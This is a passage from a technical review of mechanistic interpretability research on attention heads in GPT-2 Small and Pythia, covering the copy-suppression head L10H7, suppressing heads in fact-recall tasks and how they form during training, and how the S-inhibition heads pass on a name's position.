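McDougall and colleagues' central claim is that at least 76.9% of L10H7's role on the training distribution is copy suppression. There are several reasons to be cautious about treating this percentage as a share of what the head does.

The same calculation gives high values for heads that are not known to suppress anything. McDougall and colleagues ran it on every head in layers 9 to 11. L10H7 scored highest, at 76.9%, but many others exceeded 50%. Comparing L10H7's score with theirs is therefore more informative than comparing it with zero, and shows a much smaller gap.

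The KL divergence is probably part of the reason, because it depends mostly on tokens that are already probable. Lowering the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million barely changes the distribution. Step 3 of CSPA keeps the most probable of the attended tokens. For a head that mainly affects the logits of the tokens it attends to, these are the tokens whose suppression can noticeably change the KL divergence. The QK part should therefore score high whether or not the head attends to tokens because they are predicted. The blog post *All's Fair in Love and Love* lists KL divergence's insensitivity to improbable tokens among the project's lessons.

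The researchers also repeated the calculation with loss in place of KL divergence. CSPA recovered 82% of L10H7's net effect on the loss, but only 45% when they averaged the absolute values of the changes at each position. L10H7 worsens the prediction on almost as many completions as it improves, so errors in opposite directions on different texts can cancel in the net figure but not in the absolute one. Absolute recovery reached 73.3% in the percentile of completions with the most extreme changes in loss, and the researchers attribute the low average to the many completions where L10H7 is of little use.

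There is also a mathematical reason to expect the absolute loss to give a lower figure. If an ablation shifts the logits by small amounts δ, then approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi') \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(\delta)$$

where the variance runs over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. The KL divergence therefore grows with the square of the shift, while the change in loss grows in proportion to it. Suppose CSPA reproduced exactly half of every logit change that L10H7 makes. The missing half would produce a quarter of the KL divergence, and the formula would report 75% of the effect as explained. On absolute loss, the same ablation would score 50%.

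Those two numbers are close to the reported 76.9% and 45%, which suggests that CSPA may reproduce about half the size of L10H7's logit changes. The comparison is only rough, because real errors are less uniform and some of L10H7's effects are large. By the same reasoning, a head can score above 50% on the KL measure when the ablation reproduces only 30% of its logit changes, so the other heads' scores are less surprising.

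This doesn't undermine the qualitative description. The behavioural sample, the OV weights and the QK weights all support copy suppression, and each has a baseline or a check on real text that CSPA lacks. The percentage is best used to rank heads, and by that measure copy suppression fits L10H7 better than it fits any other late head in GPT-2 Small.

### What is in the query

CSPA leaves L10H7's attention weights as they are and only filters which positions may contribute. McDougall and colleagues also ran a stricter test that recomputed the weights from the prediction alone. For each token in the text, they calculated the attention score using only the component of the residual stream along that token's unembedding vector. They left the head's output otherwise unchanged. If L10H7's attention depended only on the predicted token's logit, this should have preserved nearly all of the head's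 effect.

It preserved 25% of the effect by the KL measure, compared with 95.2% for the QK part of CSPA on the same circuit. Together, these figures indicate that L10H7 attends to predicted tokens but is guided there mostly by something other than their unembedding directions.

The most obvious failures involved proper nouns. A capitalised word received the most attention nine times as often in the intact head as in the restricted one. To address this, the researchers let the query use the unembedding vectors of all related forms of a token, and fitted a multiplier and an added constant for every token in the vocabulary. Recovery rose to 61% on text not used for fitting. The constants let some tokens attract more attention regardless of the prediction, so the 61% no longer measures the influence of the prediction alone.

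*All's Fair in Love and Love* acknowledges that the researchers long believed the token's unembedding was the main input to the query, because all their earlier experiments seemed to support this. They found out otherwise only when they intervened on the query in the running model.

The researchers give two reasons to doubt that L10H7 has a second function unrelated to copying. After the adjustment, the restricted head still differed markedly from the original on 57 of 6,000 completions, and in 39 of those the original attended most to a capitalised word. They take this as a sign that the method misses some copy suppression, though they also write that the result "clearly shows that L10H7 has other important functions".

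The second reason comes from splitting the query into a part along the predicted token's unembedding vector and a part perpendicular to it. If L10H7 often attended to a token for an unrelated reason, keeping only the first part would often destroy the attention while keeping only the second preserved it. This was rare, and where one part mattered, the other usually did too.

McDougall and colleagues do not know what the part perpendicular to the unembedding direction represents, but they found that the components that write strongly along that direction also write the perpendicular part. L10H7 may therefore be responding to something else that copying heads write to the residual stream, which would normally appear together with the prediction.

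The key side is also incomplete, since the effective embedding alone doesn't reproduce L10H7's attention. A better substitute is the vector produced by running the model with each position allowed to attend only to itself and the start marker, so that it passes through ten layers without information from its neighbours. Using this vector as the key reduced the median drop in attention to important tokens from 0.09 to 0.06. Since some drop remains, something from the surrounding text still seems to affect which word L10H7 selects.

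### One main role

The study exists in two versions with the same results for L10H7. The 2023 preprint, subtitled "Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head", presents one head with one main role across the training distribution. McDougall and colleagues published the second version at the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2024, with the subtitle "Comprehensively Understanding a Motif in Language Model Attention Heads". This version presents copy suppression as an algorithm that many heads may implement, with L10H7 as the example worked out in detail. It also adds experiments on Llama-2 and discusses suppressing heads in other models at greater length.

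The 2023 preprint also has a main-text section on experiments in which the unembedding direction explains only part of how later heads respond to the name movers. The 2024 version moves that section to an appendix. Both versions state in the main text that the idealised QK test does not fully represent how the head actually works. The main text of both includes the 95.72% but not the 25%, which is reported with the 61% in an appendix.

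L10H7 has a single main role, which is unusual for a head in this model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined every head in GPT-2 Small with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector down into a small number of more interpretable features. They estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. L10H7 is therefore easier to describe than most heads, and one phrase is unlikely to cover most of what a typical head does.

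Other studies of GPT-2 Small have found the same behaviour. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, which also uses sparse autoencoders, reports a family of features that suppress the prediction of an earlier token, and links them to copy suppression. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies L10H7 and L11H10 as negative heads in a task where the prompt names a country and the model must supply a related fact. Removing the country's identity from the two heads' outputs weakened the suppression of the country's name in layer 10, but raised the probability of the right answer only slightly. The heads were therefore mainly suppressing the word in the prompt, as copy suppression predicts. The country's name was still strongly suppressed in layer 11, so these two heads can't be the only source of the suppression.

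### Why L10H7 attends to the right name

On IOI sentences, L10H7 attends to "Mary" because the name movers have already predicted "Mary". McDougall and colleagues supported this in three ways.

They first broke down L10H7's attention score. The head gives "Mary" a higher score than the first "John", and the difference is a sum of contributions from every earlier component that feeds the query or the key. The largest came from the outputs of L9H6 and L9H9 on the query side, paired with the output of the first MLP on the key side. L9H6 and L9H9 are the two name movers in the layer before L10H7. The third name mover, L10H0, is in the same layer as L10H7 and can't influence it.

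The same result held in the weights for names in general. For each of the 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the researchers computed the output each of the two name movers would write after attending to it. They used that output as L10H7's query and ranked all 141 names by attention score. For both name movers, the median rank of the copied name was 1.

In the third test, the researchers replaced the input the negative heads receive from the name movers with the name movers' output on a sentence with unrelated names. The average attention to "Mary" then exceeded that to the first "John" by only 0.08 in L10H7 and 0.0006 in L11H10. Adding extra copies of L9H9's output to the query increased the attention to "Mary".

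This last test is the most useful one for interpreting attention patterns because it changes the prediction that reaches the head without changing the sentence. Although "Mary" was still the right answer, most of L10H7's extra attention to it disappeared, so the pattern had been tracking what earlier layers were about to output.

L10H7 does attend to the right name in IOI sentences, but it doesn't help the model produce that name. GPT-2 Small nearly always favours the right name in these sentences, so a head that attends to whatever the model predicts will almost always attend to the right name. Testing more sentences of the same kind would therefore only seem to confirm the mistaken label. Text on which earlier layers predict the wrong word can show whether the head attends to the right word or the predicted one. At the end of "All's fair in love and", L10H7 attends to "love", which the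 earlier layers wrongly predict as the next word.

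## Suppressing heads in other models and tasks, and why they form

Other heads besides L10H7 also lower the logit of the token they attend to. Olsson and colleagues had already noticed such heads in large models and called them "anti-copying prefix search" heads. McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads. Like an induction head, an anti-induction head attends from a repeated token A to the token B that followed it earlier, but it lowers the logit of B instead of raising it.

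### Anti-induction and copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues suspected that anti-induction was another case of copy suppression. They gave heads from several models two scores, one for suppressing the next token in repeated sequences of random tokens and one for copy suppression on IOI sentences. The scores were strongly correlated among heads that scored positive on both. L10H7 scored highest of any head in GPT-2 Small on both tests.

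Random tokens contain no names or grammar, so a head that suppresses in both settings can't be using a method specific to IOI. But the correlation leaves out heads that suppress on only one of the two tests, so it doesn't show that every negative head is general.

Copy suppression could also explain why an anti-induction head has an induction pattern. When A recurs after an earlier AB, induction heads in earlier layers predict B. A head that attends to whatever token the model predicts will then attend to the earlier B without searching for the earlier A. This probably describes L10H7, given what McDougall and colleagues found about its queries. Removing the earlier-layer induction heads would test this explanation in other models, because a head that does its own search would still attend to B.

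McDougall and colleagues also looked for copy suppression in the weights of GPT-2 Medium, a larger model in the same family. They repeated the test of whether a head, given a predicted token as the query, prefers the same token as the key. The two heads that did this most clearly were among the three most negative heads on IOI. The test uses no text, so this agreement is good evidence that the mechanism is similar. They also found weaker copy suppression in EleutherAI's Pythia models, but they did not work out the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium or Pythia as they had for L10H7.

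### Suppressing heads that help with IOI

In GPT-2 Small, the negative heads lower the logit of the correct name on IOI. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* found that copy-suppression heads in Pythia instead help with the task, because they lower the logit of the wrong name. According to the paper, this happens because earlier layers already predict both names strongly, and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often.

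Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, measured this in three Pythia models. In each model, they replaced every head's output with an average, one head at a time, and selected the head whose replacement most reduced the logit difference. With "John" as the repeated name, the selected heads behaved as follows:

| Model | Head | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on the logit of "John" | Fall in logit difference when replaced |
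|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | L8H9 | 0.934 | −6.22 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-410M | L12H12 | 0.336 | −2.10 | 1.76 |
| Pythia-1B | L11H0 | 0.527 | −7.27 | 1.59 |

L8H9's attention pattern is as misleading as L10H7's, but in the opposite direction. The model's preference for the right name is much weaker without L8H9, although the head gives 93% of its attention to the wrong name and so appears to cause errors. The models still chose the right name in 78%, 90% and 99% of cases after the replacement, so other components also contribute.

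Dahiya and Blondin's selection method could find only suppressing heads that help with the task. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists L8H9 alongside two other heads in Pythia-160M, L9H1 and L9H5, that lower the logit of the right name, so the same model contains suppressing heads with opposite effects on the task. Dahiya and Blondin also did not test whether L8H9 attends to "John" because earlier layers predict it, as copy suppression requires, or because the name occurs twice.

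### Facts against the prompt

Suppressing heads also appear when a prompt contradicts something the model has learned. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can repeat "Google" or recall "Apple". Across 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2 Small preferred the false answer 96% of the time.

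Ortu and colleagues projected each head's output onto the unembedding and compared its effects on the two answers. The heads that most favoured the false answer included L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, the name movers from IOI. L10H7 and L11H10 favoured the true answer and together accounted for about 70% of all head contributions toward it.

All these heads attended mainly to the false answer ("Google" in the example). L10H7 and L11H10 lowered the false answer's logit more than any other heads, and they did not promote the true answer. Ablating both reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

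To strengthen the two heads, they then multiplied the heads' attention from the last token to the false answer by 5. They did this after the softmax, so the other attention weights stayed the same and each head wrote five times as much from that position. The share of true answers rose from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, doing the same to three heads (L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8) raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

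#### Do these heads favour the truth?

Ortu and colleagues describe L10H7 and L11H10 as supporting a "factual mechanism", but also note that the heads suppress copying. Every prompt in their dataset contained a false statement, so a head that suppresses false statements and a head that suppresses any repeated statement would have behaved the same way on it.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested whether the heads suppress only falsehoods by putting the true answer in the first sentence of the prompt: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should have made little difference, but the share of true answers fell steadily. In GPT-2 Small, it dropped below 90% with the attention multiplied by 5, and below 70% with it multiplied by 10. In Pythia-6.9B, it also fell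 below 70% at 10, and the other answers were mostly "the" or "also".

A multiplier of 10 takes a head far outside its normal range, and with a multiplier of 100, GPT-2 Small almost never gave the true answer on the original prompts. But when Campregher and colleagues applied multipliers up to 10 to random heads in the same layers, the model mostly kept repeating the false answer. General disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the effect on the original prompts. The test with true statements is strong evidence that these heads suppress copying whether or not the copied statement is true.

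When the heads are strengthened, many of the true answers GPT-2 Small gives may be copied from the subject rather than recalled. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contains the true answer, as in a question about who makes the "Honda Aviator". With a multiplier of 10, the model gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but to only 23% of the others, and for 45% of the others it gave neither answer. The gap between the two groups was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B. Strengthening the heads raised its true answers from about 30% to about 40% on prompts whose subject doesn't contain the answer, so it seems to recall more facts.

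Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results of Ortu and colleagues but found a problem with the data. The dataset was meant to include only facts the model knew, yet without the false statement, GPT-2 Small ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts again and also tried ending them with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". This change of wording alone raised the share of true answers from about 5% to about 50%.

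They then strengthened L10H7 and L11H10 on the question prompts:

| GPT-2 Small, 4,329 question prompts | True answer | False answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Attention to the false answer × 5 | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

The intervention removed about 2,000 false answers but added only about 600 true ones. True answers rose to 94% of the prompts where the model gave one of the two answers, a figure that greatly overstates how well the heads recover facts.

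#### Differences between subjects

A head's effect can also depend on the kind of answer. In GPT-2 Small, Campregher and colleagues found that the strongest heads varied in strength between categories such as locations and organisations, but each always favoured the same side, either the true answer or the false one. In Pythia-6.9B, L18H10 and L24H5 favoured the false answer in some categories and the true one in others. Their effects averaged close to zero over the whole dataset, so a search based on averages would miss them, although L24H5 often had a large effect on individual prompts. A label like "suppressing head" may therefore need to specify which categories it applies to.

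### Larger and newer models

There is little evidence about suppressing heads in the large models of 2025 and 2026. Dotsinski and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, and found that individual heads mattered less. One head, L27H20, strongly favoured the false answer, while support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Switching off L27H20, or multiplying by 5 the attention of the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

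Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that Llama may spread this work over more heads, or that their method may have missed the important ones. They selected heads by projecting outputs onto the unembedding, which detects only direct effects, and about half of the final logit for both answers appeared suddenly in the last layer. They expect the same difficulty in newer and larger models. Their result is a reason not to assume that every model has an equivalent of L10H7, but it does not show that suppression is absent.

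### Why training might produce suppressing heads

Training reduces the average loss, and a short calculation shows when suppression does that. Let *p* be the probability the model gives to a token in a certain kind of context, and *q* the share of cases in which that token really comes next. If *z* is the token's logit, then

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{average loss}}{\partial z} = p - q$$

Lowering the logit therefore helps whenever the model overestimates the token's probability, even if the token is usually right. Suppose earlier layers give a repetition a probability of 0.99, but it is right only nine times in ten, and only one other token is possible. A head that lowers the probability to 0.9 raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.11 in nine cases and lowers it from 4.61 to 2.30 in the tenth. The average loss falls from 0.47 to 0.33, so a suppressing head can be useful even if it makes most predictions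 worse. This may be part of the reason L10H7 harms almost as many completions as it helps.

McDougall and colleagues propose three possible reasons why a model would give too much probability to words already in the text, but they call all three speculative.

#### Hedging against overconfidence

Once a prediction is nearly certain, raising its logit further barely reduces the loss if the prediction is right but increases it a lot if the prediction is wrong. Negative heads might form to lower the logits of such predictions.

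McDougall and colleagues measured how each head affects the entropy of GPT-2 Small's predictions, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. Most heads lower the entropy. L10H7 raises it the most, and L11H10 and L8H10 also raise it noticeably.

They also measured calibration, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. Their score is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 1 for one that is always certain. In their plot, L10H7 reduces overconfidence while most other heads increase it. According to the text, removing L10H7's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. This conflicts with the plot, since removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. The entropy result agrees with the plot, so the direction in the text is probably reversed, and the intact model may be the slightly underconfident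 one.

Even with its direction settled, the effect on calibration is weak evidence about why the head formed. Any head that suppresses likely tokens will tend to raise entropy and lower confidence, whatever caused it to form. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be incidental.

#### Correcting naive copying

Most words become more likely to occur again once they have appeared in a text, so heads in early layers could learn to copy words without much regard to context. Later heads could then learn to correct the resulting mistakes, such as the prediction of "love and love" in GPT-2 Small.

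This theory fits the finding that L10H7 mostly does not suppress words like "of" and "the". One occurrence of "of" is little evidence that the word will appear again, so there is no reason to copy it and therefore no copying to correct. But McDougall and colleagues point out that the other two theories also predict this. Function words tend to have short unembedding vectors in GPT-2 Small, which may lower the model's confidence when it predicts them and make them less likely to repeat through the tied embeddings described next.

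#### Offsetting tied embeddings

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a token's embedding tends to raise that token's own logit. A suppressing head could cancel this effect.

The main evidence for this theory is that the strongest negative heads McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 Small and in Stanford's retrained versions of GPT-2, all of which tie the two matrices. But Pythia has separate matrices and still shows copy suppression, so tied embeddings can't be necessary for suppression, though they might strengthen it. Pythia's developers also trained it without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so suppression doesn't depend on dropout either.

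### What training checkpoints show

A trained head's current use may differ from the reason it formed. L10H7's suppression of related word forms, for instance, could have developed after the head already suppressed exact repetitions. Checkpoints make it possible to look at a head as it forms, and McDougall and colleagues suggested a test for each theory:

- If the head hedges against overconfidence, the completions it first improves should be ones where the model was almost certain of a wrong token.
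- If it corrects naive copying, it should form at about the time other heads start to copy.
- If it offsets tied embeddings, it should attend mostly to the current token early in training.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* found that heads that copy names emerge after about 2 to 8 billion training tokens in Pythia models of various sizes. Copy-suppression heads emerge on the same timescale, though how quickly and strongly they develop varies. This fits the naive-copying theory but does not show which type of head forms first.

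Dahiya and Blondin examined the order more closely, using the fact that Pythia models get worse at IOI before they get better. After 2,000 training steps, or about 4 billion tokens, Pythia-160M chose the right name in only 32% of cases. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout. The same dip below chance occurred in all nine other training runs they checked, which varied the random seed, the order of the data or the initial parameters.

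The researchers first looked for heads that caused the wrong preference. At the low point, 21 of the model's 144 heads passed a test for harming the right answer on a separate set of prompts. Replacing those heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name improved the logit difference by 0.80. To check that the heads were copying, the researchers replaced only their value vectors at the first "John" with those from a sentence that had "Mary" there. The heads' output shifted towards "Mary", as it should if they copy the name at that position.

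L8H9, the model's later suppressor, was almost inactive at that point:

| Pythia-160M | Attention of L8H9 to the second "John" | Direct effect on the logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| End of training | 0.934 | −6.22 |

Dahiya and Blondin then put the fully trained parameters of L8H9 into the model from step 2,000, changing nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value. Equivalent transplants moved it 68% of the way in Pythia-410M and 41% in Pythia-1B. The early models therefore already contained enough information for a trained suppressor to use.

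Two of Stanford's GPT-2 runs show a similar order. At step 1,500, information about the repeated name was already harming the right answer, but replacing the head that later became the main suppressor had almost no effect. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered the logit difference by 1.93 in one run and 1.51 in the other.

The naive-copying theory is the best supported of the three because it predicts the observed order, with copying before suppression. The overconfidence theory looks weaker on these prompts, because at the low point Pythia-160M gave the repeated name an average probability of only 2.4%. But IOI sentences are a narrow sample, and L8H9 could have formed because it helped with other text, where the model may have been much more confident. Neither checkpoint study ran McDougall and colleagues' tests for overconfidence or tied embeddings.

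The order also doesn't prove that copying causes suppression to form. Dahiya and Blondin note that suppression may become useful only once the model has learned to copy, or that something in the training data may determine the order. They suggest changing the data or interfering with copying during training, then measuring whether suppression still develops. If suppressing heads formed at the usual point in training in a model that never learned to copy, the naive-copying theory would be wrong.

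## Heads that pass on a token's position: the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 Small

The S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 Small (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) attend to one occurrence of a name but mostly pass on the position of another occurrence. They differ from suppressing heads, which act on the token they attend to.

Wang and colleagues call the two occurrences of "John" in an IOI sentence S1 and S2, where S stands for "subject". They found the S-inhibition heads by working backwards from the name movers. A name mover copies whatever name it attends to, so they needed to explain why it attends to "Mary". The vector at "Mary" can contain little about the task because the name comes so early in the sentence, so they looked at the name movers' queries, which come from the last position. They used path patching to replace each earlier head's contribution to those queries, and the logit difference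 fell clearly for these four heads. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to "Mary".

From the last position, these four heads give S2 an average weight of 0.51. This suggests that they fetch the name "John" so that the name movers can avoid it. The label is partly right. Wang and colleagues found two signals in the heads' output:

- The token signal identifies the repeated name and steers the name movers away from that name wherever it occurs.
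- The position signal identifies where S1 stands and steers the name movers away from that position, whatever name is there.

### Separating the name from its position

The two signals agree within any one sentence, so Wang and colleagues used altered sentences to make them conflict. They ran the model on an altered sentence and saved the four heads' outputs. They then ran it on the original sentence, inserted those outputs, and recomputed everything after them. If the heads transmit only the name, changing the position in the altered sentence should make no difference.

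They used three alterations, alone or combined:

- replacing both names with random ones, which keeps the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant;
- swapping "Mary" and the first "John", which inverts only the position signal;
- replacing the second "John" with "Mary", which inverts both signals, because the repeated name is now "Mary" and its first occurrence is in the other slot.

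Together with the unaltered sentence, this gives six cases. Wang and colleagues summarised the results with a formula:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the repeated name first occurs in the original slot and −1 if it occurs in the other. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 if the repeated name is the original one, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is the other name. For the sentence with "Mary and John", the six cases look like this:

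| Sentence that supplies the heads' outputs | $S_{\text{pos}}$ | $S_{\text{tok}}$ | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John gave | 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Anna and Peter … Peter gave | 1 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | 1 | −1 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary … John gave | −1 | 1 | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Peter and Anna … Peter gave | −1 | 0 | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | −1 | −1 | −3.16 | −3.30 |

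The third and fourth rows give the most direct comparison of the two signals. The logit for "Mary" is still 1.77 higher than the logit for "John" when only the name is wrong, but it is 0.99 lower when only the position is wrong. Inverting the position changes the logit difference by about 4.6 on average, and inverting the name changes it by about 2.

The formula's two coefficients are the best fit to the six values, but its prediction is too low in every row. The errors range from 0.14 to 0.45 and average 0.28, or about 8% of the original logit difference (Wang and colleagues give 7%). Adding a constant of 0.28 reduces the average error to 0.10. A constant makes sense because the rest of the model still receives the original sentence and may slightly favour "Mary" whatever the four heads write. With the constant, the effects of the two signals are close to additive.

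The same design works for other heads. The experimenter lists the properties of the attended position that the head could be passing on, finds inputs that vary each property separately, and transplants only the head's output. The design can't distinguish properties that always change together, and this limitation mattered for the position signal.

### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads attend to S2, so they must read the position of S1 from the vector at S2, where earlier heads have stored it. Wang and colleagues patched the paths from earlier heads at S2 to the S-inhibition heads' values. Four heads had a clear effect, and their attention patterns divide them into two pairs:

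| Heads | Attention from S2 | Behaviour on random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| L0H1 and L3H0 (duplicate-token heads) | to S1 | attend strongly to an earlier copy of the current token |
| L5H5 and L6H9 (induction heads) | to the token after S1 | attend to the token that followed the earlier copy and raise its logit |

Both patterns depend on S1's position, so the output of either pair could contain that position. To test this, the researchers replaced the outputs of both pairs with outputs from sentences that had an altered position signal. The logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences that had a different repeated name in the same place caused less than 8% of that fall.

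These earlier heads therefore supply most of the position signal, but not most of the token signal. The vector at S2 already represents the name "John", so the S-inhibition heads can probably read the name directly from it. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) and *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) both say that duplicate-token heads pass on the name as well as the position. That may be true of what the heads write, but the 8% result suggests that the model hardly needs this second copy of the name.

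#### Induction heads as pointers

L5H5 and L6H9 have a normal induction pattern in IOI sentences. In the example, they attend from the second "John" to "went", which followed the first "John" (S1). The S-inhibition heads use the output of these two heads as information about S1's position. The attention pattern alone would suggest that the two heads predict "went" as the next word, and they do predict the next token this way on repeated random tokens.

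Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the induction heads produce this pointer, or check whether the duplicate-token heads copy positional information from the embeddings. *Decomposing Representation Space* points out that the token after S1 is "and" if "John" is the first of the two names, and a word like "went" if "John" is the second. An induction head that copies the next token in the usual way would therefore also indicate the order of the names. If this is how L5H5 and L6H9 produce the pointer, they may be doing exactly what they do elsewhere, and only the later use of their output is different.

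#### Heads that act through the keys

Earlier heads can also affect how strongly the S-inhibition heads attend to S2 by changing the keys there. Wang and colleagues found that three more heads, L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9, help the model in this way. They call these heads "fuzzy" because their attention is spread out. L5H8, for example, gives the token after S1 a weight of less than 0.1, although only the start token gets more. The researchers suspect the three heads amplify the position signal. The duplicate-token heads L0H1 and L3H0 hinder the task through the keys, although they help it by another route.

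The circuit in the preprint has 26 heads in seven classes, counting the fuzzy heads. The abstract of Wang and colleagues' published paper on the ICLR 2023 website and a workshop abstract both give 28 heads in seven classes, but neither lists the heads. The conference page probably carries an earlier abstract, and the difference doesn't affect the account of the position signal.

#### Duplicates outside the standard sentences

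In ordinary IOI sentences, S2 is both a repeated name and the subject of the last clause, so the attention pattern doesn't show which property makes the S-inhibition heads attend to it. Wang and colleagues also tested texts in which both names recur, by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The S-inhibition heads then attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", as expected if their attention depends on duplication. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of cases. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened in only 0.4% of cases, so the added length did not cause the errors.

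### What kind of position it is

Wang and colleagues expected the position signal to carry mostly relative information, such as the distance between S1 and S2. To test this, they patched the S-inhibition heads with outputs from sentences that had a longer opening but the same distance between S1 and S2. The logit difference only changed from 3.56 to 3.57, so the signal doesn't depend on S1's absolute position in the text.

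They admitted that they did not fully know what the signal was, and called this one of the most interesting directions for further work. They could not have answered this question with their data, because all 15 templates join the two names with "and". Swapping the names therefore changes three things at once: the distance from S1 to S2, whether "John" is the first or second name, and whether "John" comes before or after "and".

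Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguished between these possibilities by removing, one at a time, the features that a sparse autoencoder found in the output of layer 5's attention heads. Three of the features noticeably affected the logit difference, and all three responded to a repeated token that had earlier stood directly before or after "and".

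This suggested a hypothesis they could test without the autoencoder. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2, which include those of both induction heads, with outputs from altered sentences. On their scale, 100% means the logit difference is unchanged and 0% means it is as low as when these outputs are set to zero.

| Altered sentence | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| New names, extra text at the start and extra text between S1 and S2, but the repeated name on the same side of "and" | 93% |
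| Only "and" changed to "alongside" | 43% |

The first result rules out distance as the main signal, because the extra text between S1 and S2 changed the distance between them. The second rules out a signal based only on whether the name came first or second, because the order of the names stayed the same. Kissane and colleagues conclude that the position signal is whether the repeated name came after "and".

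The conclusion is well supported for the induction layers. However, if the signal depended entirely on the word "and", replacing it should probably have brought the figure close to zero, not 43%. GPT-2 Small may treat "alongside" as similar to "and", or part of the signal may be more general. The experiment also did not alter layers 0 and 3, so it does not show what the duplicate-token heads L0H1 and L3H0 transmit.

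### How the signal reaches the name movers

The position signal distinguishes between two cases, so a single number could carry it. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) searched the residual stream at the last position, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, for a direction that would make the model behave as if the names were in the other order. They tested it on names and templates that the search had not used. They took pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of "Mary" and "John", and replaced one sentence's value along the direction with the other's. This made the model prefer the wrong name in 74.8% of cases. The S-inhibition heads write to this direction, and it is close to the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names (cosine 0.78).

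#### When a successful patch is misleading

Makelov and colleagues also warn that a search like this can find a direction that the model doesn't use. Suppose a component holds three numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and later components ignore the first number, double the second, and add the third. Their result is *x*, which comes entirely from the third number. If an input with *x* = 1 is patched from an input with *x* = 3, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0), the component's state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the result changes from 1 to 3. The patch works by using the first number, which later components ignore, to set the second, which is normally zero, so it only seems to have located *x*.

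The researchers found a real case in the MLP of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They measured how much of the logit difference each patch removed, where more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average:

| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
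| Only the part of the direction that later components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "later components" means the queries of the three name movers. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer, although the MLP direction looks important on its own. The residual stream direction passes both checks, which are worth running whenever an optimised direction seems to reveal what a head transmits.

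#### Writing the signal by hand

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found the signal in the weights of the S-inhibition heads. They split each head's OV matrix into 64 parts, each able to write along only one direction. In each S-inhibition head, one or two parts matched the QK matrix of the name mover L9H9 much better than the rest did. Deleting a head's best-matched part generally reduced L9H9's preference for "Mary" over S1 by 7 to 14%, but doing so in L7H3 had little effect, so this head may matter less than the other three, at least for L9H9.

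They then replaced the head's entire output with a multiple of that one direction. For L8H10, a negative multiple made L9H9 avoid the first name and a positive one made it avoid the second, whichever name was repeated. The inserted vector was the same for every sentence, so it contained no name, and L8H10's attention could not influence it. Similar vectors from unrelated heads did not have this effect. This is the clearest evidence that the heads can pass on which slot the name movers should avoid without passing on the name in it.

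Merullo and colleagues also tested how much these directions matter in normal use by patching only the selected directions between sentences with opposite name orders. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference and changed the preferred name in 35% of cases.

#### Lists with more than two items

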